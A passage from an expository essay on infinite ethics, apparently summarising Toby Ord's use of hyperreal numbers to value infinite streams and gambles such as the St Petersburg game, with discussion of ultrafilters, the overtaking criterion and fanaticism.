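| Stream A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Stream B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total of B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

B leads in odd years and A leads in even ones. We could rank B higher by treating odd years as decisive, but other pairs of streams exchange the lead in other patterns. To rank every pair this way, we would have to decide, for every possible set of years, whether those years or all the others are decisive, and these decisions would have to be consistent with each other.

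This is why a complete ranking that treats all years equally has to depend on the axiom of choice. Ord cites proofs of this by William Zame (2007), Luc Lauwers (2010) and Ram Sewak Dubey (2011). The axiom allows mathematicians to assume that infinitely many selections have been made without giving a rule for making them. It guarantees that a complete ranking exists but provides no instructions for using it. Unlike Diamond's theorem, the three proofs don't need a continuity condition.

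### Ord's infinite numbers

Ord gives infinite sums numerical values using the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers. Each hyperreal corresponds to a sequence of ordinary numbers, so the running totals of an infinite sum can represent its value. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls its value ω (omega). The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … has running totals 2, 4, 6, …, so its value is 2ω, twice as much. A stream that yields nothing in the first year and one unit every year after that has the value ω − 1.

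These numbers follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. A project with a gain of ω and a loss of 2ω has a net value of −ω, and one with a benefit of 2ω and a cost of ω has a benefit/cost ratio of 2. Both results would be undefined with ∞ in place of ω.

To value the St Petersburg gamble, Ord adds up its possible prizes in order of size. Each power of two contributes 1 and every other amount contributes nothing, so the running total up to a prize of N is the logarithm of N to base 2, rounded down. The gamble is therefore worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A chance p of playing is worth p times as much as playing for certain. For the same reason, someone who wagers for God only if a coin lands heads gets half the value of wagering outright, which answers Hájek's objection to Pascal.

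The values depend on the order of addition. Adding the gamble's terms toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. After a million terms, the running total is a million in that order but only 19 if we go through the prizes dollar by dollar.

Adding up prizes in order of size can even obscure an obvious comparison. If we count prizes up to 8, the St Petersburg gamble's prizes of 2, 4 and 8 contribute 3 units. Petrograd's next prize after 3 and 5 is 9, so it contributes only 2.75. Once we count up to 9, Petrograd leads by 3.875 to 3, but it falls slightly behind again at 16 and at every later power of two. Ord suggests adding up the outcomes by probability instead, from worst to best. That would put Petrograd ahead by almost exactly 1, much as in Meacham's theory.

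When a lead keeps changing, the answer depends on an ultrafilter, an arbitrary choice of which sets of positions in a sequence are decisive. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its value is (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions are decisive and −ω/2 if the even ones are. Constructing an ultrafilter requires the axiom of choice, so nobody can fully specify one.

Ord therefore relies only on conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter, but those conclusions rank streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does. The hyperreals also let people measure how much better one stream is than another and combine endless streams with probabilities, but they don't rank the pairs that overtaking leaves unranked.

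The method also needs a natural order. Time has one, but Ord sees no way to apply the method to an infinite collection of people in no particular order. If they are spread through space, someone has to choose where to start counting.

### Can any number equal the gamble's worth?

Russell and Isaacs argue that the St Petersburg gamble has no fair price, whatever kind of utilities we use, including hyperreals. Anything worth more than every finite amount would be better than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite amount.

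Ord's own numbers illustrate the problem. They give the St Petersburg gamble the same value as a future that is certain to bring one unit of benefit in each of the years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing in other years, because that future's running totals count the powers of two. Yet the future's total benefit is certain to exceed any finite amount, while the gamble is certain to bring only a finite amount.

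One could reply that no certain outcome can have such a value. Ord thinks this reply has a significant drawback, because these values arise naturally when benefits last for ever but become rarer. Ord's best guess is that we should give up, at least in infinite cases, the principle that a prospect can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

This argument doesn't apply to Colyvan's and Meacham's theories, since they compare gambles without assigning each one a value. But in both theories the St Petersburg gamble is still better than any finite payoff, which is the preference that led Lin to pay for a pointless trip.

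### Tiny chances of vast gains

Colyvan's and Meacham's theories still rank the one-in-a-billion gamble above the certain 1,000, because they match expected value in finite cases. Under the overtaking criterion, a permanent gain of 0.001 units a year also outweighs any finite loss today.

Hyperreal values give tiny chances more influence over decisions than ordinary infinity did. Under ordinary infinity, funding the research programme tied with buying lunch, so the donor had no reason to choose the programme. But if the programme's success is worth ω and a donation raises its chance by one in 10^50, the donation adds ω/10^50 in expected value, which is more than the value of any finite number of lives that bed nets could save. Breaking the tie therefore makes the warning in *Keeping it Real* about unlimited giving correct.

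Ord accepts that the method is fanatical in this sense, and points out that Pascal's mugging raises a similar problem with finite stakes. Ord suspects that the solution is a limit on how much morality can demand, so that funding the research would be better but buying the nets would still be permissible. This limit would allow a donor to buy nets, but it gives a funder who wants to do the most good no reason to choose them.
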